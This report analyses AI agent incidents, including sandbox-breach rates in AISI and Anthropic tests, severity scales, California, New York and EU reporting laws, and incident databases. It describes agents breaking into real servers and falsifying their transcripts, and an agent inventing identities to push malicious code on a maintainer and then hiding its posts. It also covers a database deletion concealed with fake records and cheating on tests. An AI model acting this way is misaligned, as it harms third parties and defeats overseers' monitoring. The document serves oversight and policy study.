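A model's belief that it is in a simulation makes these tests less predictive of public use where the situation is clearly real. It reduces their predictive value much less where an agent has to judge from ambiguous signs, because a tendency to settle on the convenient answer could cause harm there too. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything, but its own tests give some reason to doubt this. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that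 the model could complete only by probing or breaking a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary about 60% of the time, Opus 5 did so 15% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never did.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. That seems right, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

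### The rates in the 2026 tests

The published counts do allow some simple calculations.

| Runs | Runs with the behaviour counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Anthropic's July review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |

AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates count different things, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous AISI's agents were. AISI counted any run with an unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. Most of AISI's ten runs might not count by Anthropic's standard.

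The totals differ even more. All of AISI's agents had internet access by design. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which it believed Claude could have obtained access, and it doesn't say how many had a working connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among them would be 0.6%, about 140 times the rate across all 141,006. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as severe as the four it knew about. Seven runs out of 481 million is 0.0000015%, but that rate is so low mostly because Anthropic searched so many transcripts.

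Even AISI's own figures should be read with caution. The 8.2% depends on how often AISI ran each model, and would have been higher if more of the runs had used Mythos 5. With only 43 runs, the 21% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 11% to 35%. That range assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because later agents found and used what earlier ones had left on GitHub. Some of the prompts were also faulty.

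Mythos 5 also seems unusual, so its rate isn't representative of AI agents in general. Anthropic had trained another version of the model with exercises in respecting limits, but released the one trained without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

None of these rates carries over to public use, where most people don't ask an agent to break into anything and the developer's filters are on. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, AISI's technical report lists the disabled filters among five possible contributing factors. Anthropic checked its own safeguards against the three incidents it had disclosed in July and found that its filters against hacking would have stopped all three almost immediately. The automated check in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of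 Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. No single correction would therefore turn a rate from these tests into a rate for customers. Even a much lower rate could produce many incidents, because customers run agents far more often than testers do.

### Whether the 2026 tests count as deployment

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considers the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases together. It places them at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale, partly because it concludes that they "manifested in deployment, not just in testing". But AISI says its own incident occurred "in a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use". An OpenAI spokesperson likewise told Scientific American that AISI's test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

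Much of this disagreement comes from the word "deployment". Incidents reach IST's Level 2 partly by moving from a test environment to a production environment, meaning live systems that people rely on. Hugging Face's servers and the database that Opus 4.7 got into were both in production, so IST is right that the effects went beyond testing. But OpenAI had not deployed the agents that attacked Hugging Face's servers. IST's wording does not distinguish between whether the victim's systems were in production and whether the agent had been deployed.

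The AISI case fits IST's reading less well, because the maintainer kept the malicious code out of the project. IST still finds it the most concerning case because it combined several warning signs, including deception and manipulation. IST attributes 15 of 17 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5, while AISI counts 17 of 19.

AISI is right about the purpose of the run and the safeguards, and it adds that the models it tested are not commercially available in that configuration. Its statement that there is "no clear indication" of similar activity outside tests is less reassuring, because such activity could easily go unseen. AISI noticed its own agents only through unusual network traffic, and the two victims that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. Agents have also overreached in ordinary use, as in the PocketOS case, though without deception nearly as elaborate. The July events are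 best described as evaluations that affected real people, because calling them just tests leaves out the effect on the maintainer, and calling them deployment wrongly suggests that customers were using these agents with the filters off.

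## How serious an incident is, in research scales and in law

IST and AISI disagreed about the July events partly because they were judging how serious the events were. A severity scale should let different people reach the same grade from the same facts. To do that, it has to combine at least five things:

- the harm done;
- the harm narrowly avoided;
- the number of people or organisations affected;
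- whether anyone can undo the damage;
- how hard the agent was to stop.

Incidents are often serious in some of these respects and minor in others. PocketOS's customers suffered real disruption, and the deletion took nine seconds, which left no time to stop the agent, but Railway recovered the data. In AISI's tests, nobody is known to have suffered harm, but the unsanctioned actions went on for up to three days, and malicious code stayed out of a real project because a maintainer refused it. To give an incident a single grade, a scale needs a rule for weighing these facts, and the two scales below use very different rules.

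### Apollo Research's three degrees

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) places events on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by preventing the AI system from doing more damage and by halting any process it has already started. Persistence doesn't include repairing the damage, so Railway's recovery of the data would not lower the PocketOS incident's score on that axis.

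| Degree | Harm | Containment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Relatively easy | Below about $1.4 billion |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost | From about $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | Impossible | Existential catastrophe |

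Stix and colleagues based their degrees of loss of control on a review of 130 works, where they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of the term. Only 12 were described in enough detail to estimate their economic cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Based on these estimates, eight scenarios fell in the bounded category and four, all of them human extinction, fell in the strict one.

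The $1.4 billion boundary comes from a risk assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. In that assessment, a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if losses reached $1 billion, a figure that Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. They chose the highest economic threshold in the assessment. The threshold for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was $100 million, so an AI system that caused $500 million of flooding would be a national-level event by the department's threshold but a deviation on Apollo's scale.

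To plot the scenarios, Stix and colleagues convert the cost into a score between 0 and 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62, and each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points. A loss of $14 million scores 48, which looks fairly close to 62 although the damage is a hundred times smaller.

Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both axes of their scale, so in practice it has only one. They argue that harm which is harder to interrupt lasts longer and therefore costs more. That is plausible for blackouts and pandemics, but an agent that did little damage and was almost impossible to stop would score low on both axes, even though people worried about loss of control would particularly want to know about it.

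Stix and colleagues also infer from their review that no event so far counts as "loss of control". The inference is weak, because people who write scenarios usually choose disasters worth warning about, and the requirement for a cost estimate may have favoured large ones. The cost of extinction, for example, is unusually easy to estimate. The lack of small events in this literature doesn't show that researchers would refuse to call them loss of control.

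Their practical reason for a high boundary is better. If every disobedient agent counts as a loss of control, officials may stop paying attention before a serious case occurs. They therefore class Replit's database deletion as a deviation, as well as a purchase OpenAI's Operator made after a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They accept that some deviations may be early warnings of more serious incidents.

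### The Institute for Security and Technology's six levels

The scale that IST applied to the July events takes its method from military intelligence, in which analysts agree in advance on what to look for, such as a build-up of equipment, and then record what they see. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, call a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control an "indicator". An "indication" is a documented case of that behaviour, whether in a laboratory or in ordinary use. They list seven indicators:

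- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weakly supervised situations.
- **Deception:** systematically creating false beliefs, including by leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond set limits.
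- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training. In one experiment, an agent trained on a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run right, and it ignored coins placed elsewhere.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing alignment over repeated deployment.

The summary of the report announces five warning levels, but the schema itself has six, numbered from 0 to 5.

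| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; behaviour in deployment is sporadic |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or growing frequency, sophistication or coordination |
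| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that act outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or an AI system has succeeded in pursuing misaligned goals, with cascading effects |

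The schema combines two kinds of scale. Its models include the United Kingdom's terrorism threat levels, which describe the general danger at a given time, and a US schema for grading individual cyber incidents. The phrase "widespread production incidents" can only describe the general situation, while "three or more indicators in a single case" describes one event. It is also unclear from the wording whether an event must meet all the criteria in the main part of Level 4 or just one.

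Replit's deletion reaches Level 4, the second-highest level, if meeting one criterion is enough, although it falls into the lowest of Apollo's three degrees. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and they see deception, self-preservation and scheming in its behaviour. The Level 4 grade also depends on seeing self-preservation and scheming in what may only have been an attempt to make the work look finished.

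### The malicious-code attempt on both scales

AISI's most serious case, in which an agent invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept malicious code, is at most a deviation on Apollo's scale. AISI found no resulting harm and stopped the runs quickly once it noticed them. Even if the investigation and clean-up cost $10 million, which seems far too high, the score would be about 47, well short of 62.

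The grade is low partly because it leaves out harm that was narrowly avoided. An analyst could try to include that harm by multiplying the cost of a successful attack by its chance of success. For example, a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss is an expected loss of $10 million, which would again give a score of about 47. But nobody has published either number for this case, and an average doesn't show how large the loss could be.

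On the other scale, IST finds three indicators in the case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The agent also edited its earlier posts to look harmless, which is good evidence of concealment. The case would be Level 4 if one criterion is enough, but not if all are required, because there was no measurable harm and the incident was not widespread. It might be Level 1 if it counts as a controlled evaluation.

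IST chose Level 2 for the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI events together. It cited the move from testing to production and the fact that all the events involved the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. It also noted that they all happened with some filters off, no real-time monitoring and a route to the internet.

Level 2 reasonably describes the general situation in early August 2026, when the known cases were few and had happened in unusual conditions. But that grade doesn't follow from the schema for the AISI case alone, and IST doesn't explain why a case with three indicators fell below Levels 3 and 4. IST also lists scheming among the behaviours that worried it, but doesn't attribute scheming to any of the three events when discussing them individually.

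In the assessment it published on 6 August, IST found only two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. METR and Redwood later reported that some of the agents had tried to alter their transcripts. Deception would arguably be a third indicator, so the Hugging Face case now has the same problem as AISI's.

### What the laws require developers to report

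A reporting law needs a threshold instead of a grade, because a developer either has to report an event or doesn't. The main laws set different thresholds.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
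| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Critical harm, or one of four kinds of event that give evidence of an increased risk of it | 72 hours | Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, as amended, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same four kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority |
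| EU AI Act, with the general-purpose AI Code of Practice | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### California's critical safety incidents

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

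- **Weights:** somebody accesses, modifies or removes a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

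A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evade the control of its developer or user.

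SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but the omission matters less because this category also requires death or bodily injury. If a developer could not shut down a model for a month but nobody was hurt, the category would not apply. A federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal is much broader. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of a loss-of-control scenario, which includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, and so would cover the gym booking.

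### The Hugging Face intrusion under SB 53

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His view carries weight because his office receives the reports, but it is not a court ruling. California's attorney general has since announced his own investigation into the attack.

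The three categories that require harm are easy to rule out because nobody died or suffered a known injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the remaining category, deception, in July and found it "far from clear" that the event qualified. The analysis that follows is not a ruling.

The first condition is deception against the developer, meant to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public reporting didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that some agents had falsified entries in their transcripts, which makes this condition easier to meet. Developers also use transcripts to monitor their agents, so falsifying entries seems close to what the law describes, though a defender of OpenAI could argue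 that these were small trials meant to fool an automated scorer.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's. It covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception against the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exclusion more broadly, reporting that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios come closer to the exclusion because they tested for misbehaviour, although the blackmail targeted a fictional manager rather than the developer.

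The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The argument for a report is that the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of a catastrophic risk. On the other side, Arnold and Llerena point out that the event fell far short of mass injury or billion-dollar losses, and that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the potential consequences of agents' actions. The wording also ties the increased risk to the manner of the deception, and a few trial edits to transcripts are weak evidence of that. The official's conclusion is probably right, but the question is less clear-cut than it seemed when he spoke.

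AISI's malicious-code case falls outside SB 53's deception category because the agent deceived a maintainer and members of the public, and the law covers only deception against the developer. This case, which IST found the most concerning, would therefore not have been reportable in California even if it had happened at a developer's own offices, unless it had led to injury or catastrophic harm.

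### New York before and after its amendment

The RAISE Act as passed would probably have required a report. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets out its definition of a "safety incident". One kind was actual critical harm, which the Act set at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in specified ways. The definition also covered four events if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of such harm:

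- a frontier model autonomously behaving other than at a user's request;
- theft, misuse, unauthorised access to or escape of a model's weights;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not behave as OpenAI had asked, and they got past technical controls. A developer could still dispute whether the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the increase did not have to be "material", and nobody had to prove deception. This analysis applies a definition that never took effect. Under it, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to notify the state's attorney general and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, as the law firm Willkie (2025) explains.

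Of the definitions compared here, this one also came closest to addressing whether an AI system had acted on its own. Without its requirement for evidence of increased risk, it would have covered almost any overreach, including the gym case. The requirement should have excluded most ordinary mistakes, though developers and regulators would have had to argue over what counted as evidence.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought the Act closer to California law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has the same four categories as SB 53. Arnold and Llerena say Illinois's SB 315 defines the term identically. The amended Act was not in force in July 2026, so it imposed no duty to report the attack. If it had been, that duty would have depended on the same doubtful deception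 category as in California.

New York's version is still stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days, and according to the State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, they must report whenever they reasonably believe one has occurred. A developer still investigating whether its agents had deceived it might therefore have to report before it was sure.

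### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

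The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines that start when a company learns of its model's involvement. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other kinds of serious harm.

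The Code lists loss of control among the systemic risks that companies must assess and reduce, but not as a separate trigger. It defines loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, this definition would cover the Replit deletion, because Lemkin could not reliably direct the agent. Stix and colleagues argue against that reading because the Code also describes systemic risks as having a significant impact on the EU market.

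For the Hugging Face incident, the five-day deadline looks like the best fit, since agents broke into another company's production servers. This is analysis, not a decision by the AI Office. But the Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a strict reader could also require the breach to have led to one of the four outcomes it lists. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which may count as serious harm to property. The agents also used real people's login credentials and read some data about customers' searches. If that involved personal data, it might have infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights.

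Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and it is also uncertain whether the reporting duty covers a model that a company has not placed on the EU market. The argument for a mandatory report seems stronger in the EU than in California, but a company could reasonably contest it.

### How much a mandatory report would have revealed

If the reporting deadlines had run from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked the company's agents to the attack, a report would have been due by 23 July under New York's 72-hour rule, 25 July under the EU Code's five-day rule and 4 August in California. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before all three deadlines. A legal duty would therefore have done little to speed up disclosure here, though it might matter more for a company that preferred to say nothing.

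A Californian report also contains very little: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the public will see only an annual summary without names. OpenAI's voluntary announcement gave the public more information than such a report would have.

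Arnold and Llerena want broader triggers, so that developers would report events that are unexpected or reveal a failure of safety measures, even if nobody has been hurt. They argue that a developer often can't tell whether an agent was deceptive until after an investigation, and that a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Both positions are defensible, but the current threshold excludes much of what regulators could learn from near misses. Since the attack, OpenAI has asked California to toughen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

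The governor's office says that SB 53 was designed to be updated, and the law requires an annual review of some definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. The review covers only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to. The legislature would have to change the definition of a critical safety incident separately.

Even with broader triggers, a developer that never searches for incidents may never have any to report, because California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic learned of its incidents only because it searched its old transcripts.

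## How researchers have catalogued incidents

The reports that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services are not public, so anyone comparing incidents has to use collections that researchers and editors have built from news stories, company disclosures and social media. One collection lists 44 incidents, another 487 and a third 698. The counts differ mainly because the compilers searched different places and disagreed about what to include and when two reports describe the same event.

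### The general databases

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its collection of incidents with four public ones that cover all kinds of AI systems.

| Collection | What enters | One record | Standard coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | An incident, linked to public reports | Harms, with optional extra taxonomies |
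| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | An incident or controversy | Risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | A cluster of news articles | Type of harm, severity, people affected, geography |
| MIT tracker | Incidents from the AI Incident Database | The same incident, coded again | Cause, area of risk, severity of harm |

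The AI Incident Database's *Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) page groups 13 reports under a single incident, the model's attack on a real company during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic found that the model attacked the company in four separate runs, all of which this one record covers. The OECD monitor, by contrast, has several entries for the Hugging Face intrusion, so adding up its entries would count that event more than once.

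All four collections depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that news coverage favours events that are new, emotive or clearly harmful, and so tends to miss technical failures that hurt nobody. They add that a report can take days to months to reach a database.

MIT's tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and adds no incidents of its own. The model has labelled about half of the incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. It has labelled only 2% of incidents as happening before deployment, so test incidents like AISI's are a very small part of this record. MIT reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but warns that some labels are probably wrong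 and that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

### The overlap between two databases

Neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database comes close to covering every reported agent incident. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the incidents in each database that had the word "agent" in their titles. AIAAIC had 20 and the AI Incident Database had 16. Only six of the 30 different incidents, or 20%, were in both.

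Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population. If incidents had entered the two databases independently, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53, which would leave 23 incidents in neither. But both databases draw on news reports, so widely covered events are likely to appear in both, and unreported events can't appear in either. This pushes the estimate down. An event might also have "agent" in its title in one database and "chatbot" or "coding tool" in the other, which would hide some of the overlap and push the estimate up. The safest conclusion is that a search of one database will miss many incidents that are easy to find in another.

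### Twelve ways for an interaction to fail

Wang and colleagues used the two databases to study what goes wrong between people and agents. They picked candidates from 3,754 records by product name, by the databases' "agentic" tags and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates and checking each candidate against its sources, they had 695 incidents.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 "failure modes" based on where the interaction broke down, and an incident can have more than one. They also coded the agent's autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of its contributions, and high if the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched.

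| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Of which high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| When something goes wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
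| | Intervention or handoff fails | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Gradual drift in behaviour | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |

The categories describe what the people involved could have known, stopped or undone. Wang and colleagues use Replit's deletion to illustrate insufficient control, PocketOS to illustrate a lack of time to intervene, the attack on Shambaugh to illustrate a boundary violation, and the gym case to illustrate a harm that nobody could repair. The categories help product designers identify the missing control, but they are less useful for judging whether an agent exceeded its authority, because they don't distinguish an error from overreach or a breach of a prohibition.

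The count of 695 incidents is also much larger than the number of times an agent acted on its own. Wang and colleagues define "agent" broadly enough to include an Alexa speaker that played loud music at two in the morning, a Tesla on Autopilot and a consultancy report with invented references. They coded 453 of the 695 (65%) as low autonomy.

The coding seems reliable. When two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, they agreed very closely on autonomy (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and fairly closely on the failure modes (0.74 to 0.93). The search was incomplete. In a random sample of 280 records the search had left out, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, it missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as it found. All 23 fit the existing categories.

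In the table, 54 of the 60 incidents without a timely intervention involved high autonomy. This may be because autonomy leaves people less time to react, but Wang and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from the sizes of the groups. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so newer products and changing press interest could explain some of the pattern.

They also list facts that neither database records: how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, and who was harmed. Kumar and colleagues say the AI Incident Database has an optional question about autonomy. Both descriptions are fair, because the question is part of CSET's taxonomy, which has not been applied to most entries.

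### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to record some of these missing facts. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company reports, academic papers and court records, and found 602 candidates. Removing 115 duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record must have a source they could retrieve and an exact supporting quotation. They did not count another 52 leads that lacked such a source.

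The registry covers more than agents' actions. A record may describe an event, a campaign of attacks, a security advisory or a product weakness that nobody is known to have exploited. A campaign counts as one record even if it has thousands of victims. The registry excludes deepfakes, disputes about training data, studies of biased outputs and most cases in which somebody only persuaded a chatbot to say something forbidden.

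Three of the labels matter most for judging whether an AI system acted on its own: causal role (who or what acted), disclosure class (how the event came to light) and realised harm (whether a real party suffered a consequence). In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. A paper about this weakness calls it a "real-world" exploit, but the registry labels it "demonstrated" because nobody has documented harm to a customer. The Replit deletion a month later counts as realised harm.

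### Why 38% is not a risk of harm

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. The breakdown by disclosure class shows why this figure can't be taken as the rate at which agents cause harm when something goes wrong.

| How the event came to light | Records | Realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
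| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

Events in the wild and safety failures together account for 202 records, of which 179 involve harm. Disclosures and demonstrations account for 285, of which five involve harm. The overall share is the average of these two groups, weighted by size:

(202/487) × (179/202) + (285/487) × (5/285) = 184/487 ≈ 38%.

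The share of cases with harm depends heavily on how many disclosures and demonstrations are counted. If security researchers published another 285, again with harm in five, the share would fall to 24%, even though no agent had become safer. If Kumar and colleagues had left out disclosures and demonstrations altogether, it would be 89%.

The 89% doesn't measure the risk of harm either. People usually report a safety failure because it hurt someone, and only five of the 92 safety failures in the registry were harmless. Disclosures and demonstrations are nearly always harmless because researchers try not to hurt anyone. There were five exceptions, including a demonstration in which the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

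The registry also draws heavily on a few sources. In 336 of its records, a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or code) itself acted, and 81 of these (24%) involve realised harm. The largest single source, an independent security-research site, contributed 75 of the 336 records, none of which involve realised harm. Without that site, the share with realised harm would be 31% (81 of 261), and without the ten largest sources it would be 40%.

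In the registry, realised harm is more common among more autonomous systems, but this pattern disappears after adjusting for disclosure class. Among those 336 records, the share with realised harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. More than half of the records on fully autonomous agents come from the wild or from safety failures, compared with two of the 25 on agents that need approval. Kumar and colleagues also calculated that, across the whole registry, the shares would be 42%, 41%, 34% and 45% if every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure classes. Some of these figures rest on very few records, so the registry isn't enough to determine whether autonomy makes a difference.

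### The 113 debatable records

According to the registry, the agent acted in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, and a person acted on the system's output in 36. In the remaining two, researchers only elicited a response. Kumar and colleagues mark the causal role as debatable in 113 records (23%).

This uncertainty hardly affects their statistics. Among agents that acted, the share with realised harm falls from 33% to 32% if they drop all the debatable records, and it stays between 27% and 42% even if they resolve every doubtful case in whichever direction moves the share most. The uncertainty matters more for individual cases, because a careful reader could dispute who acted in almost a quarter of the records, and any of those might be somebody's candidate for the first case of its kind.

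"Agent acted" is also a broad label. It includes agents that an attacker tricked with hidden instructions, as long as no person made a choice between the trick and the action. Only 82 of the 380 records are safety failures, in which no attacker supplied the trigger. Some of these 82 concern physical machines that don't use generative AI. Another 38 concern generative systems, and 34 of those involve realised harm. These 38 records, about 8% of the registry, come closest to cases of an AI agent doing damage on its own, though they may include ordinary errors within an agent's scope.

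One person did most of the labeling. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's answers, so Kumar and colleagues rightly don't report a measure of agreement. Their employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. Many details are also missing. For 390 records, the sources have no information on whether any safeguard worked.

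Kumar and colleagues recommend using the registry to find gaps in safety tests, which doesn't require the shares to be representative. They compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that all involve an attacker planting instructions for an agent to find. The registry contains 92 safety failures without an attacker. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for failures of this kind, such as the Replit deletion.

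### METR's 44 incidents

In June 2026, METR's smaller, more selective collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. Few of them are incidents in the OECD's sense, since a case needs no victim to qualify for METR's list, and an agent cheating on a test can be enough.

The cases come from three places:

- METR's own evaluations of companies' models supplied 18. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the most interesting after a quick review.
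- Public documents supplied 24, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of these happened in real use.
- Companies supplied two anonymously.

METR leaves out evaluations designed to elicit misbehaviour, so Anthropic's blackmail scenarios don't appear. Anthropic accounts for a large share of the public cases, probably because it publishes so much.

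METR scores each case on two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it wasn't meant to have. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Examples in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) include lying to users and discouraging them from investigating a falsehood.

Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down. Unlike the severity scales of Apollo Research and IST, these tiers grade the agent's conduct and leave out the damage. PocketOS's nine-second deletion, which the agent did nothing to hide, would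 score low on deception however much damage it did.

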